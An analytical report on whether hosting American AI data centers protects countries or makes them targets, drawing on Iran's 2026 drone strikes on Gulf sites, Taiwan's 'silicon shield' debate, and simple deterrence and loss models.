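# Does hosting AI data centers protect a country or make it a target?

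## Hosting AI compute and the two rival claims about it

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips companies use to build and run artificial intelligence models. The chips, together with the halls that power and cool them, are called compute. Governments in the Persian Gulf, Europe and Asia compete to have American companies put compute on their territory. Some of them hope for protection as well as tax revenue, because they expect the United States to defend a country that holds so much American computing. Critics expect hosting to make a country a target instead, because a data center is expensive, easy to damage and impossible to move.

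Most data centers look like plain warehouses from outside, but they hold long rows of server racks, with industrial cooling equipment and backup generators close by. A traditional site might draw 20 megawatts, as much as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes, according to *Data Center Warfare*, a Modern War Institute essay by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College. AI chips need far more power. A rack of them can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a campus of five gigawatts. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

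*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) puts the cost of building a gigawatt of compute at $30 billion to $50 billion. Computing equipment makes up roughly four fifths of a data center's capital cost, so an attack that reaches the server halls threatens most of the investment.

Data centers do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training builds a model and can occupy one very large cluster of chips. Inference runs the finished model for users. Many sites also do ordinary cloud computing for banks, shops and ministries, and operators are refitting older halls to hold chips for both AI and cloud work. The largest operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run cloud data centers worldwide and are called hyperscalers.

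### Why companies build abroad

About three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025. Companies look elsewhere mainly because they want electricity soon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt site in ten countries and found that each year of delay costs an American project about $550 million, out of a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it less, about $441 million. They estimate that a large project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, though these estimates leave out the effects of the war with Iran. The model relies mostly on public data, and the researchers trust the ranking more than any single figure.

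Money is another of the Gulf's attractions. Gulf governments are willing to wait for returns, and they often provide the project's capital, which takes much of the risk off the American partner. Soliman writes that only the Gulf's state funds are investing on the scale that a gigawatt of computing capacity requires. That is too strong, since the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute in 2026.

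Nearness to users also affects where companies build data centers. Soliman calculates that a request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach a Gulf data center and come back, against 150 to 200 for one on the American East Coast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that such delays matter for most AI uses today, though they expect them to matter more for driverless cars and industrial robots. They also consider the law important, because many countries require companies to process some data at home. Delays and data laws explain little about where companies put training sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that training depends far less on location than inference does. Having many nearby customers will attract inference data centers, but a country that wants the giant training clusters has to offer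 power and capital.

Hosting involves three parties. The host is the country where a foreign company's data centers stand. The patron is the state whose companies own or use the compute and which might defend the host. In nearly every current case, the patron is the United States. The adversary is the state or armed group that might attack. For an Amazon site in Bahrain, Bahrain is the host, the United States is the patron and Iran is the obvious adversary. The host can tax and inspect the site, but it does not automatically control the models that run there. The patron's government usually owns nothing at the site. Its stake comes through private companies, which have security guards but no air defenses.

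### The claim of protection and the claim of danger

Both claims are about deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by changing what the attacker expects to follow. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. A heavy lock deters a bicycle thief this way, and air defenses around a data center serve the same purpose. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens a penalty afterwards, as a fine does for parking in front of a hydrant. In extended deterrence, someone other than the victim makes the threat, as when an older sister warns that anyone who hits her brother will have to deal with her. Her threat is harder to believe than one he makes for himself, because she would be taking a risk for someone else.

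The argument for protection starts from the patron's self-interest. If American companies have invested tens of billions of dollars in a small country, and their customers, perhaps including the US armed forces, rely on what runs there, an attack would hurt the United States directly. Washington would then have reason to defend the host with or without a treaty, and an adversary that understood this would stay away. If the adversary's own companies used the same technology, it would have a further reason not to attack, since it would be damaging itself. People first made this argument about Taiwan's chip factories and called it the silicon shield. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Gulf governments had bet on a version of it based on data centers, and Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations likened the bet to an insurance policy. *If Compute is the New Oil*, by Mona Yacoubian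 and Sam Zabin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports the first step of the argument, that the patron becomes tied to the host. It predicts that compute, like oil, "will bind Washington to the Gulf".

Yacoubian and Zabin warn that Iran and its allied groups, which have attacked pipelines and refineries in the past, could target data centers too, and they do not claim that this tie keeps adversaries away. A patron can also be bound to a region without having decided to fight for any particular country in it. Still, Brookings worries that if many training clusters are built abroad, the United States may have to take on new security commitments to defend them, which is what the host countries hope for. Nobody had evidence either way at the start of 2026. Semafor called the argument untested when it described the Gulf states' bet on February 25,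 days before war broke out.

Vogt and Kollars argue that data centers appeal to any adversary that wants to cause harm or disrupt military operations, because the sites are large, fixed and dependent on local power and water, and because a single hit harms every organization that relies on them. An attack can also cost very little compared with the facility. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can take out. One drone will not demolish a campus, but Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment notes in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that losing some of the chillers can be enough to take a site fully offline.

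A harsher version of the claim is that the nationality of the compute draws the attack. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* attributes the targeting to the Gulf states' decision to build with America rather than China. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, is more measured. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia think a strike on any foreign company's data center would have scared investors in much the same way, but that American ownership added to the effect because technology companies drive the US stock market.

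On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

### When an attack pays

The two claims concern the same decision, the adversary's, and it helps to write that decision down. The inequality here is a deliberate simplification and comes from no published model. An attack pays when

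p × B > S + q × R

where

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds,
- B is what the adversary gains if it does,
- S is what the adversary itself expects to lose from the damage,
- q is the chance that the patron responds,
- R is what that response would cost the adversary.

Every term in the inequality is the adversary's estimate, in some common unit, and the estimates can be badly wrong. Denial lowers p, and punishment raises q × R. When the patron punishes on the host's behalf, that product is extended deterrence. The inequality omits the price of the weapons, which is usually small, and any retaliation by the host itself. It also assumes that one decision-maker weighs these terms, but RUSI leaves open whether Iran's leadership or a junior commander chose the March targets.

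The chance p applies to the whole attack, not to each weapon. About 5 percent of the drones Iran launched up to May 6, 2026 got through, according to Soliman's figures. If each drone had that chance independently, a salvo of twenty would have about a 64 percent chance of landing at least one hit. R covers only the extra punishment that this particular attack brings, so it may be small if the patron is already bombing the adversary's cities, however angry the patron becomes.

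An American victim does not by itself justify setting q at one. After the March strikes, Emily Harding's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by CSIS, urged Washington to adopt a clear policy of treating an attack on critical US companies' assets as an attack on the United States, which implies that no such policy was in force.

S varies greatly with the adversary. Iran had almost nothing of its own in Amazon's Gulf data centers. China has more to lose, because Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a small but growing presence in the region, and a war that wrecked the local grid or the cables would hurt them too.

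The gain B has three parts, which depend on different facts about a site. The first is military effect: the strike takes away computing that enemy forces use. This was probably a minor part of what Iran could count on in March because, as RUSI argues, Iran very likely did not know whether American or Israeli forces were using those buildings. The second is coercive pressure, the use of damage, or the threat of more, to make governments and companies change course. Frozen payment apps and frightened investors add to this pressure, and Axios warns that data centers "can be held hostage". Such pressure can work even if no military uses the site, as long as the public notices the outage. The third part is slowing a rival's AI. This effect is close to nothing for a data center that serves banking apps but could be very large for a frontier training cluster, where, as Brookings stresses, so much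 value sits in one facility that its loss could quickly become a strategic setback.

Size is a rough guide to the mixture. Soliman distinguishes a 50-megawatt site that serves local businesses, a 500-megawatt campus that anchors a region's cloud and inference, and a five-gigawatt cluster that can train frontier models. B rises with size, but so does the patron's stake, and therefore probably q. S may rise too if more of the world, including the adversary, comes to use the site. Largely the same features make a data center worth defending and worth attacking, so its importance alone doesn't show whether hosting it protects a country or makes it a target.

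### Total risk and added risk

A host country may be in great danger for reasons unrelated to computing. Gulf states had American bases and oil installations long before they had AI campuses. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi oil-processing plants disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production, and CSIS observes that the region's critical assets were at risk "even before data centers". Atalan, in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, writes that data centers are still not the main military targets, though cheap drones have made them easier to target. An attack on a host country therefore does not show that its data centers caused the attack, and years of peace would not show that they prevented one. Judging their effect requires comparing the host's risk with the risk the same country would face from the same adversary without them.

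In the terms of the inequality, what counts is the change in each quantity. If p and R stay the same, hosting makes an attack more attractive when

p × (rise in B) > (rise in S) + R × (rise in q)

Believers in protection are betting that the right-hand side is larger. Their critics are betting on the left.

Two hypothetical hosts show how both claims can be right. Each has p = 0.5 and R = 80, in arbitrary units, and in each a data center raises B, S and q together.

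| | B | S | q | Expected gain (p × B) | Expected cost (S + q × R) | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host A, without data center | 40 | 2 | 0.20 | 20 | 18 | Yes, by 2 |
| Host A, with data center | 60 | 6 | 0.50 | 30 | 46 | No, short by 16 |
| Host B, without data center | 30 | 2 | 0.20 | 15 | 18 | No, short by 3 |
| Host B, with data center | 60 | 3 | 0.25 | 30 | 23 | Yes, by 7 |

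Host A becomes a richer target but is safer, because the adversary now thinks the patron is as likely as not to respond. Host B becomes an equally rich target, but the adversary thinks its patron is hardly more likely to respond than before, so an attack that was not worthwhile now is. To deter the attack, Host B would need that probability, q, to reach about 0.34. To be as safe as it was before hosting the data centers, it would need a q of nearly 0.38, almost double the original figure.

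A third host could be one that an adversary already had ample reason to attack, with an expected gain of 40 and an expected cost of 20 before the data center was built. If the data center adds 5 to the gain and 15 to the cost, the adversary's net gain falls from 20 to 10, and attacking is still worthwhile. When the adversary attacks and some missiles hit the data center, onlookers conclude that the compute drew them, although it had halved the adversary's incentive.

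## The argument that chips protect Taiwan

The argument that chips protect Taiwan, known as the silicon shield, is 25 years older than the Gulf's bet on data centers. Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims and that the United States has no treaty obligation to defend. Its most important chip factories, called fabs, belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. Taiwan's supposed protection therefore comes largely from a Taiwanese company's factories, whereas a Gulf host houses somebody else's equipment.

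### From Addison to "silicon shield 2.0"

Craig Addison, a former editor of an electronics trade magazine, pointed out in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000) that Taiwan had become the world's third-largest producer of computer hardware. He argued that a Chinese attack would cut off much of that supply, wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares and badly hurt American companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco. Washington had deliberately left unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, but Addison thought American dependence on Taiwan's hardware made American action "highly probable". He compared the situation to the Gulf War, in which he believed the American-led coalition cared more about Kuwait's oil than about Kuwait.

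In the essay, Addison hardly mentions China's own need for Taiwanese hardware. He expected China's president, Jiang Zemin, to show restraint because Jiang was an engineer and former electronics minister who would understand what the loss of a Taiwanese fab would do to the world's computer industry.

Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, took up the phrase two decades later in *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy* (Tsai, 2021). She wrote that the chip industry lets Taiwan "protect itself and others" from authoritarian governments that try to disrupt supply chains, which extended the claim beyond Taiwan's own safety. The essay also describes Taiwan's spending on mobile anti-ship missiles and its plans for a stronger reserve force, so Tsai was not offering chips as a substitute for weapons.

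By 2024 TSMC was building fabs abroad, and some Taiwanese feared they were losing their protection. Wu Jieh-min, a research fellow at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, responded in The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0* that the plants in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden extend Taiwan's influence, because they tie more governments to a production system that Taiwan leads. He also wants the United States and its allies to give Taiwan security assurances and a larger role in international bodies in return, which suggests that dependence alone does not guarantee protection.

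### What China and the United States would each lose

*The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, separates two mechanisms that the metaphor combines. China may hold back because a war would interrupt its own chip imports. It may also hold back because the United States needs Taiwan's chips and is therefore more likely to fight. Either mechanism can weaken without the other. In the inequality for when an attack is worthwhile, the first raises S, the adversary's own loss, and the second raises q, the chance that the patron responds.

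China's stake in Taiwan's chip supply is large but shrinking. It bought 53.8 percent of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, according to ISDP, down from 61.2 percent in 2020.

The United States depends on Taiwan most for the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Roger Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* cites a similar figure, 92 percent, from a 2023 estimate by the US International Trade Commission. That estimate covers every generation of logic chip below 10 nanometers (smaller numbers mean newer generations), a broad definition of "most advanced" now that TSMC is building factories for 2-nanometer chips. Taiwan has only about 21 percent of the world's total chipmaking capacity. Liu also cites studies estimating that a major disruption in Taiwan would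 raise American logic-chip prices by more than half.

### Objections and replies

China's claim to Taiwan is political, and governments sometimes accept heavy losses for political aims. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, considers the shield a weak deterrent because Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it sees no other way to unification. Even TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who defends the idea, does so conditionally. In AsiaNews' *For its own 'well-being', China won't invade Taiwan, says TSMC founder* (2022), he says that China will not invade if it wants economic well-being. Supporters can reply that losing the chips would add to the sanctions, lost trade and casualties that China would expect anyway, and could tip a close decision even if it didn't outweigh unification by itself. The chips would matter much less if Chinese leaders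 thought they were about to lose Taiwan for good.

Others worry that China would invade to capture the fabs. Defense Priorities calls them a hollow prize because fighting could damage the buildings, the engineers might not stay, and the United States and its allies could cut off essential supplies, including the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar point in the Taipei Times (2022), saying that nobody can control the company by force because it relies on constant contact with suppliers abroad. These arguments answer the fear of capture well, but an attacker may be willing to destroy what it can't use. Chih-Yuan Lu, president of the Taiwanese chipmaker Macronix, compared the industry to a piece of jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself. In remarks that Addison recounts on SemiWiki, Lu said that robbers will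 come for the jade, and one of them may break it at the last moment to keep it from another.

Mark Liu later rejected the silicon shield. In a New York Times interview quoted by 9to5Mac (2023), he said that semiconductors would not lead China to invade and would not stop it either, because China would "not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors". A year earlier he had said that the interruption to chip supplies would make people "think twice". The two statements are consistent if he believed that a war would harm everyone but that this harm would not determine Beijing's decision. His statements are weak evidence about that decision, because he had no access to Beijing's deliberations and, as the head of a company with customers in both China and America, had good commercial reasons to keep it out of the argument. His denial also counts as much against the idea that chips attract an attack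 as against the idea that they prevent one.

The journalist Julien Oeuillet objected in the Taipei Times that Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most, while Washington has wanted to keep the island out of communist hands since 1945. The 1945 date is a little early, since President Truman ruled out military involvement in January 1950 and reversed himself only when the Korean War began that June. Still, the US Navy was guarding the Taiwan Strait decades before TSMC existed. This also weakens Addison's view that Washington was partly protecting Taiwan's exports when it sent two aircraft carrier groups after Chinese missile tests in 1996. The history shows that q was well above zero without chips, but not whether chips have raised it further.

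Taiwan could also become easier to invade if it relies on its chips for protection. Defense Priorities suspects that such reliance has contributed to low defense spending. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reported that David Feith, a former White House official, told a Taipei forum that Taiwan's role in AI is irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. Feith added that too little investment in asymmetric defense (relatively cheap weapons that would inflict heavy losses on an invader) would be worrying. If Taiwan neglects such weapons because it trusts its chips, p rises along with S and q. There is little evidence beyond suspicion that it has done so, and by 2025 the government was planning to spend more than 3 percent of GDP on defense.

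The last objection concerns Arizona, where TSMC is building its largest group of fabs outside Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Dilemma* warns that if Americans defend Taiwan mainly for its chips, they will have less of a stake in it once they can get the chips elsewhere. Wu answers that joint production deepens the relationship. In *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026), Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, says that TSMC has plans for 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, more than the United States will build. But even without matching Taiwan's capacity, the United States would need Taiwan less once it could make enough chips to get through a war.

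### From shield to target

A commentary in the Taipei Times (December 2022) warned that cutting China off from advanced chips entirely could leave it with nothing to lose by invading. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University developed the idea into a full argument in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025). They begin with the American lead in AI, which they consider narrow and due largely to better chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

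Since 2022, US export controls have increasingly barred China from buying those chips and the machines for making them. China's own chips lag behind, and it struggles to make them in quantity. Each restriction reduces what China would lose if Taiwan's most advanced fabs stopped, which weakens the first mechanism of the shield.

American dependence has not fallen as fast. TSMC's first Arizona fab was already making chips for Nvidia in 2025, but those chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which assembles processors and memory into a usable unit. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

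An attack that stopped the fabs would therefore now slow American AI more than Chinese AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, they could hope to take Taiwan and erase the American lead in one operation. (The same motive underlies mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, the thesis that rivals will sabotage any AI project that threatens their survival.)

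China would gain less from attacking Taiwan once plants in America can meet more of America's demand for chips, so a government that wanted the full advantage would have to act before then. Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, which falls within that period. A Communist Party congress in late 2027, which may be Xi's last as leader, and the 2028 elections in Taiwan and the United States also fall within it.

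This example uses invented numbers to show how the window opens and what would close it. As in the earlier examples, p is 0.5 and R is 80. B is a political gain of 40 plus whatever China gains by slowing American AI.

| | B | S | q | Expected gain (p × B) | Expected cost (S + q × R) | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries need Taiwan's chips | 40 | 20 | 0.30 | 20 | 44 | No, short by 24 |
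| Export controls in force, America still dependent | 70 | 8 | 0.30 | 35 | 32 | Yes, by 3 |
| Arizona mature, American resolve slightly weaker | 45 | 8 | 0.20 | 22.5 | 24 | No, short by 1.5 |
| Arizona mature, American resolve much weaker | 45 | 8 | 0.10 | 22.5 | 16 | Yes, by 6.5 |

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick account for the fall in B as the Arizona plants mature. Taiwanese critics of the plants fear that q will fall. The window closes only if the fall in B has the larger effect, which with these numbers requires q to stay above about 0.18.

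The argument is coherent, but there is little direct evidence that anyone in Beijing reasons this way. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that politics will remain the main consideration and that Chinese leaders may think the talk of artificial general intelligence is overblown. The export controls also cover only the most advanced chips. China was still buying more than half of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, so it had plenty to lose. Stopping the fabs would cut off new chips but leave those already in American data centers running, so the American lead would erode over months or years.

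### Onshoring and export controls in 2026

Under a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion. NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, counted 12 planned plants in a release. The money will take years to arrive. By late September Taiwan's economics ministry had approved only $44 billion of TSMC's American investment since 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026).

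Only TSMC's first Arizona fab is in production. It makes 4-nanometer chips, and its yields, the share of chips that work, now match those in Taiwan. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that TSMC would start installing equipment in the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and in the third in September 2027. The second should reach volume production of 3-nanometer chips in 2027. Work on the site's first advanced packaging plant was still preparatory in July, according to TrendForce, so the packaging bottleneck that kept Arizona dependent on Taiwan in 2025 remained.

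According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has instead described the goal as moving 40 percent of Taiwan's supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's government called impossible. In January, before the July expansion, the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expected less than 15 percent of TSMC's advanced manufacturing to be in the United States by 2029, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. TrendForce estimates that Arizona will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond once the company completes everything it has announced. That would leave most of this capacity in Taiwan, where the government has said it will work to keep TSMC's newest technology.

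The Trump administration had relaxed some export controls by August 2025, but the main restriction has stayed in place. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) reported in September 2026 that American rules still prevented TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies. Those companies can turn instead to domestic manufacturers such as SMIC, whose best stable process is one to two generations behind. Letting Chinese companies buy more chips made in Taiwan would restore some of China's stake, but it would also help China catch up in AI.

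Taiwan's government continues to make the American half of the argument. In November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States cannot win the AI race without Taiwan. The State Department responded by praising trade ties and TSMC's investment in Arizona, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). A week later, Goldstein (2026) wrote in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the investment may come to look like a large bribe for protection, and that guarding TSMC's fabs cannot justify a war with China. Goldstein accepts that the American stake is growing and fears that this could pull the United States into a war.

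### Why peace does not prove that the shield works

China has not invaded Taiwan since Addison published his essay, but it did not invade in the half-century before either, when Taiwan's chips mattered little or did not exist. Many other factors could explain its restraint. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention the possibility of American intervention, Beijing's hope that Taiwan would eventually accept a political settlement, China's fragile economy and doubts about whether its armed forces are ready.

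The absence of an invasion is weak evidence that chips protect Taiwan, because peace was likely in any case. Suppose the chance of no invasion between 2000 and 2026 was 95 percent if chips protect Taiwan and 90 percent if they do not. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that chips protect Taiwan should now be about 51 percent confident.

A better test would look for a change in China's behavior after a change in its dependence. The export controls of October 2022 come closest, since they took away part of China's stake and no invasion followed in the next four years. This is only slight evidence that access to advanced chips was never the main thing holding Beijing back, because an invasion takes years to prepare and China's leaders may have expected to get around the controls. Military pressure short of war is an even poorer test. Tsai described almost daily Chinese flights into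 Taiwan's air defense zone since 2020, but these flights leave the fabs running, so China's need for chips gives it no reason to stop them.

### The conditions for a shield

For both mechanisms to work, the adversary must depend on the asset, the patron must be unable to replace it, and both governments must know this. If only the patron depends on the asset, the adversary can hurt the patron without doing much harm to itself, which is the danger Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe.

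An asset can become easier to replace when buyers are pressed to find alternatives. Ketagalan Media notes that the American South produced about three quarters of the world's cotton in 1861 and withheld it in the belief that Britain and France would have to intervene in the Civil War. Both countries had stockpiles, and when these ran down, many Lancashire mill workers lost their jobs. But buyers turned to Egypt and India, and neither government entered the war. Europe also found other suppliers after Russia used its natural gas as leverage in 2022. A leading-edge fab takes much longer to replace than a cotton supplier, and perhaps longer than a data center whose work can move to another site. Even so, customers have more reason to look for other suppliers when a country relies more openly on being indispensable.

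Deterrence has to work before the attack, so the attacker must know beforehand what response to expect. In Addison's own comparison, Kuwait, the United States did go to war in 1991, largely for the oil if he was right about its motives. But Iraq had already occupied Kuwait by then, because Saddam Hussein either had not expected that response or had not feared it enough.

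## Who loses when a host's data centers stop, and how much

Chips could shield Taiwan only if the United States could not easily get them elsewhere. Data centers are much easier to replace than chip factories. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). By contrast, TSMC has been investing in Arizona since 2020 and had one factory in production there by mid-2026.

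More companies know how to build large data centers than know how to make leading-edge chips. TSMC dominates leading-edge chipmaking, but Quartz (2026) reported that five hyperscalers were each due to open a data center site of a gigawatt or more in 2026. There are also many alternative locations. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, counted more than 23 gigawatts of data centers under construction at 831 sites in September 2025, with about three quarters of that capacity in the United States.

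Chips are the hardest part of a data center to replace, but a manufacturer can ship enough for a lost site fairly quickly. The first gigawatt planned for the UAE would have the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100s, the chip Epoch AI uses as its common unit. Broadcom alone shipped that much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 in the chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Installing chips takes between a few weeks and three months. But other customers have already ordered the chips, so a company that loses a site has to outbid them or wait. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so a war that stopped the fabs there would make every destroyed data center much harder to replace.

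Brookings calls the chip industry a useful but imperfect analogy for AI data centers, and doubts that they will ever be as concentrated abroad as chipmaking is in Taiwan. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Which work can move

When a data center stops, its work may continue in another building, whereas a fab's work stops with the fab. How easily a data center's work can move depends on the kind of work.

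Inference is usually the easier work to move in an emergency, although companies prefer to put it near users. Each request is a small separate job that any site with a copy of the model and some free chips can handle. Going by Soliman's figures, if a Gulf site failed, users in South Asia could be served from the American East Coast with an extra delay of perhaps a tenth or two of a second. That delay could ruin a service that steers a machine, but few people would notice it in a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply. Laws that require companies to process data within the country are a bigger obstacle, because they can forbid using a foreign site as a backup.

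A company can choose among many sites before it builds a training cluster, but a large training run is hard to move once it has started because it uses many thousands of chips linked by very fast connections, usually on one campus. If the campus fails, the company has to find another cluster big enough to continue the run and resume from its last saved copy of the model, assuming it kept one elsewhere.

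Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. If final runs still took less than a quarter of the research half, they used less than an eighth of the total. Most of a lab's work therefore consists of smaller jobs that it can move to other data centers. Ostrovsky also expects companies to link several data centers by fiber-optic cable for the largest runs, which would make training less dependent on any one site.

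Work can move from a stopped data center only if there are free chips elsewhere, and in 2026 there were few. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a competitor's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A lab can evidently move into another company's data center if it pays enough. But in a full market, work that arrives from a damaged site displaces other work, so some users still lose.

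Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an American company that loses a foreign site will often have others. It can keep its most valuable jobs running and drop the least valuable ones.

### A measure of the patron's loss

These considerations fit into a rough formula, which is again a simplification:

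L = C × u × T × V

where

- L is the patron's loss,
- C is the capacity lost, in gigawatts,
- u is the share of the work that nobody can reroute without displacing other work,
- T is the time needed to replace the capacity, in years,
- V is the value of a gigawatt of compute for a year.

Estimates of V differ by a factor of ten. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculates about $12 billion per gigawatt per year at an ordinary rental price of $3 per chip per hour. A large block of compute available soon can cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year by using the same gigawatt to run their models and selling the output. The lowest figure is consistent with OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which DIGITIMES reports averages $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. It also fits Epoch AI's figure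 of about $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt of data center capacity in the United States.

Rent measures the loss better than revenue does, because a company short of chips gives up its least profitable work first. Some of the customers it turns away will go to another American company, and the United States as a whole loses little when, for example, OpenAI's customers move to Anthropic.

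The UAE site in this example is the Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI plans to use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects a capacity of 200 megawatts in December 2026 and one gigawatt in January 2028. These dates may slip, because the latest satellite image used to estimate them is from November 2025, before the war. In late November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site's working capacity as zero. The table shows the loss if each phase were running and an attack stopped all of it.

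| Assumptions | u | T (years) | V ($ billion) | Loss, 200 MW | Loss, 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare chips elsewhere | 10% | 0.5 | 12 | $0.12 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Half the work can move | 50% | 1 | 12 | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| Half can move, chips very scarce | 50% | 1 | 50 | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Nothing can move, slow rebuilding | 100% | 2 | 50 | $20 billion | $100 billion |

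The values of u and T are guesses, and the range is wide mostly because the loss depends on how scarce chips are. Scarcity raises u, T and V together, so the loss grows faster than any one of them. The second row is the most plausible for a single site in normal conditions. Arnold expects the 14 largest listed data center operators to invest about $750 billion in 2026. A $6 billion loss would equal about three days of that investment, and even a $100 billion loss would equal only about seven weeks.

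Comparing the site with total AI capacity gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Its analysis of investment plans suggested that the total would double or triple in 2026. The last two rows of the next table extend that growth through 2027 and hold the U.S. share at 72 percent.

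| | 200 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 2.02 million |
| Cost to build, with chips | $7.6 billion | $37.9 billion |
| Compared with world AI compute at end of 2025 | 1.3% | 10% |
| Compared with world AI compute when the phase opens | 0.4–0.6% | 1.1–2.5% |
| Compared with compute in the United States when it opens | 0.6–0.9% | 1.6–3.5% |

Before the war, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favors closer AI ties with the Gulf, thought the six Gulf monarchies together might receive 5 to 10 percent of new AI chips over a decade. Even if they did, the United States would depend on the Gulf for compute far less than it depends on Taiwan for chips.

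The loss would matter much more to OpenAI than to the country. The UAE gigawatt would have more computing power than everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025, a total Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. But OpenAI is growing quickly. If it has 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, roughly what its own forecasts imply, the site would be about 8 percent of its power capacity. OpenAI would lobby hard for protection, but its loss would still be a small part of the national total.

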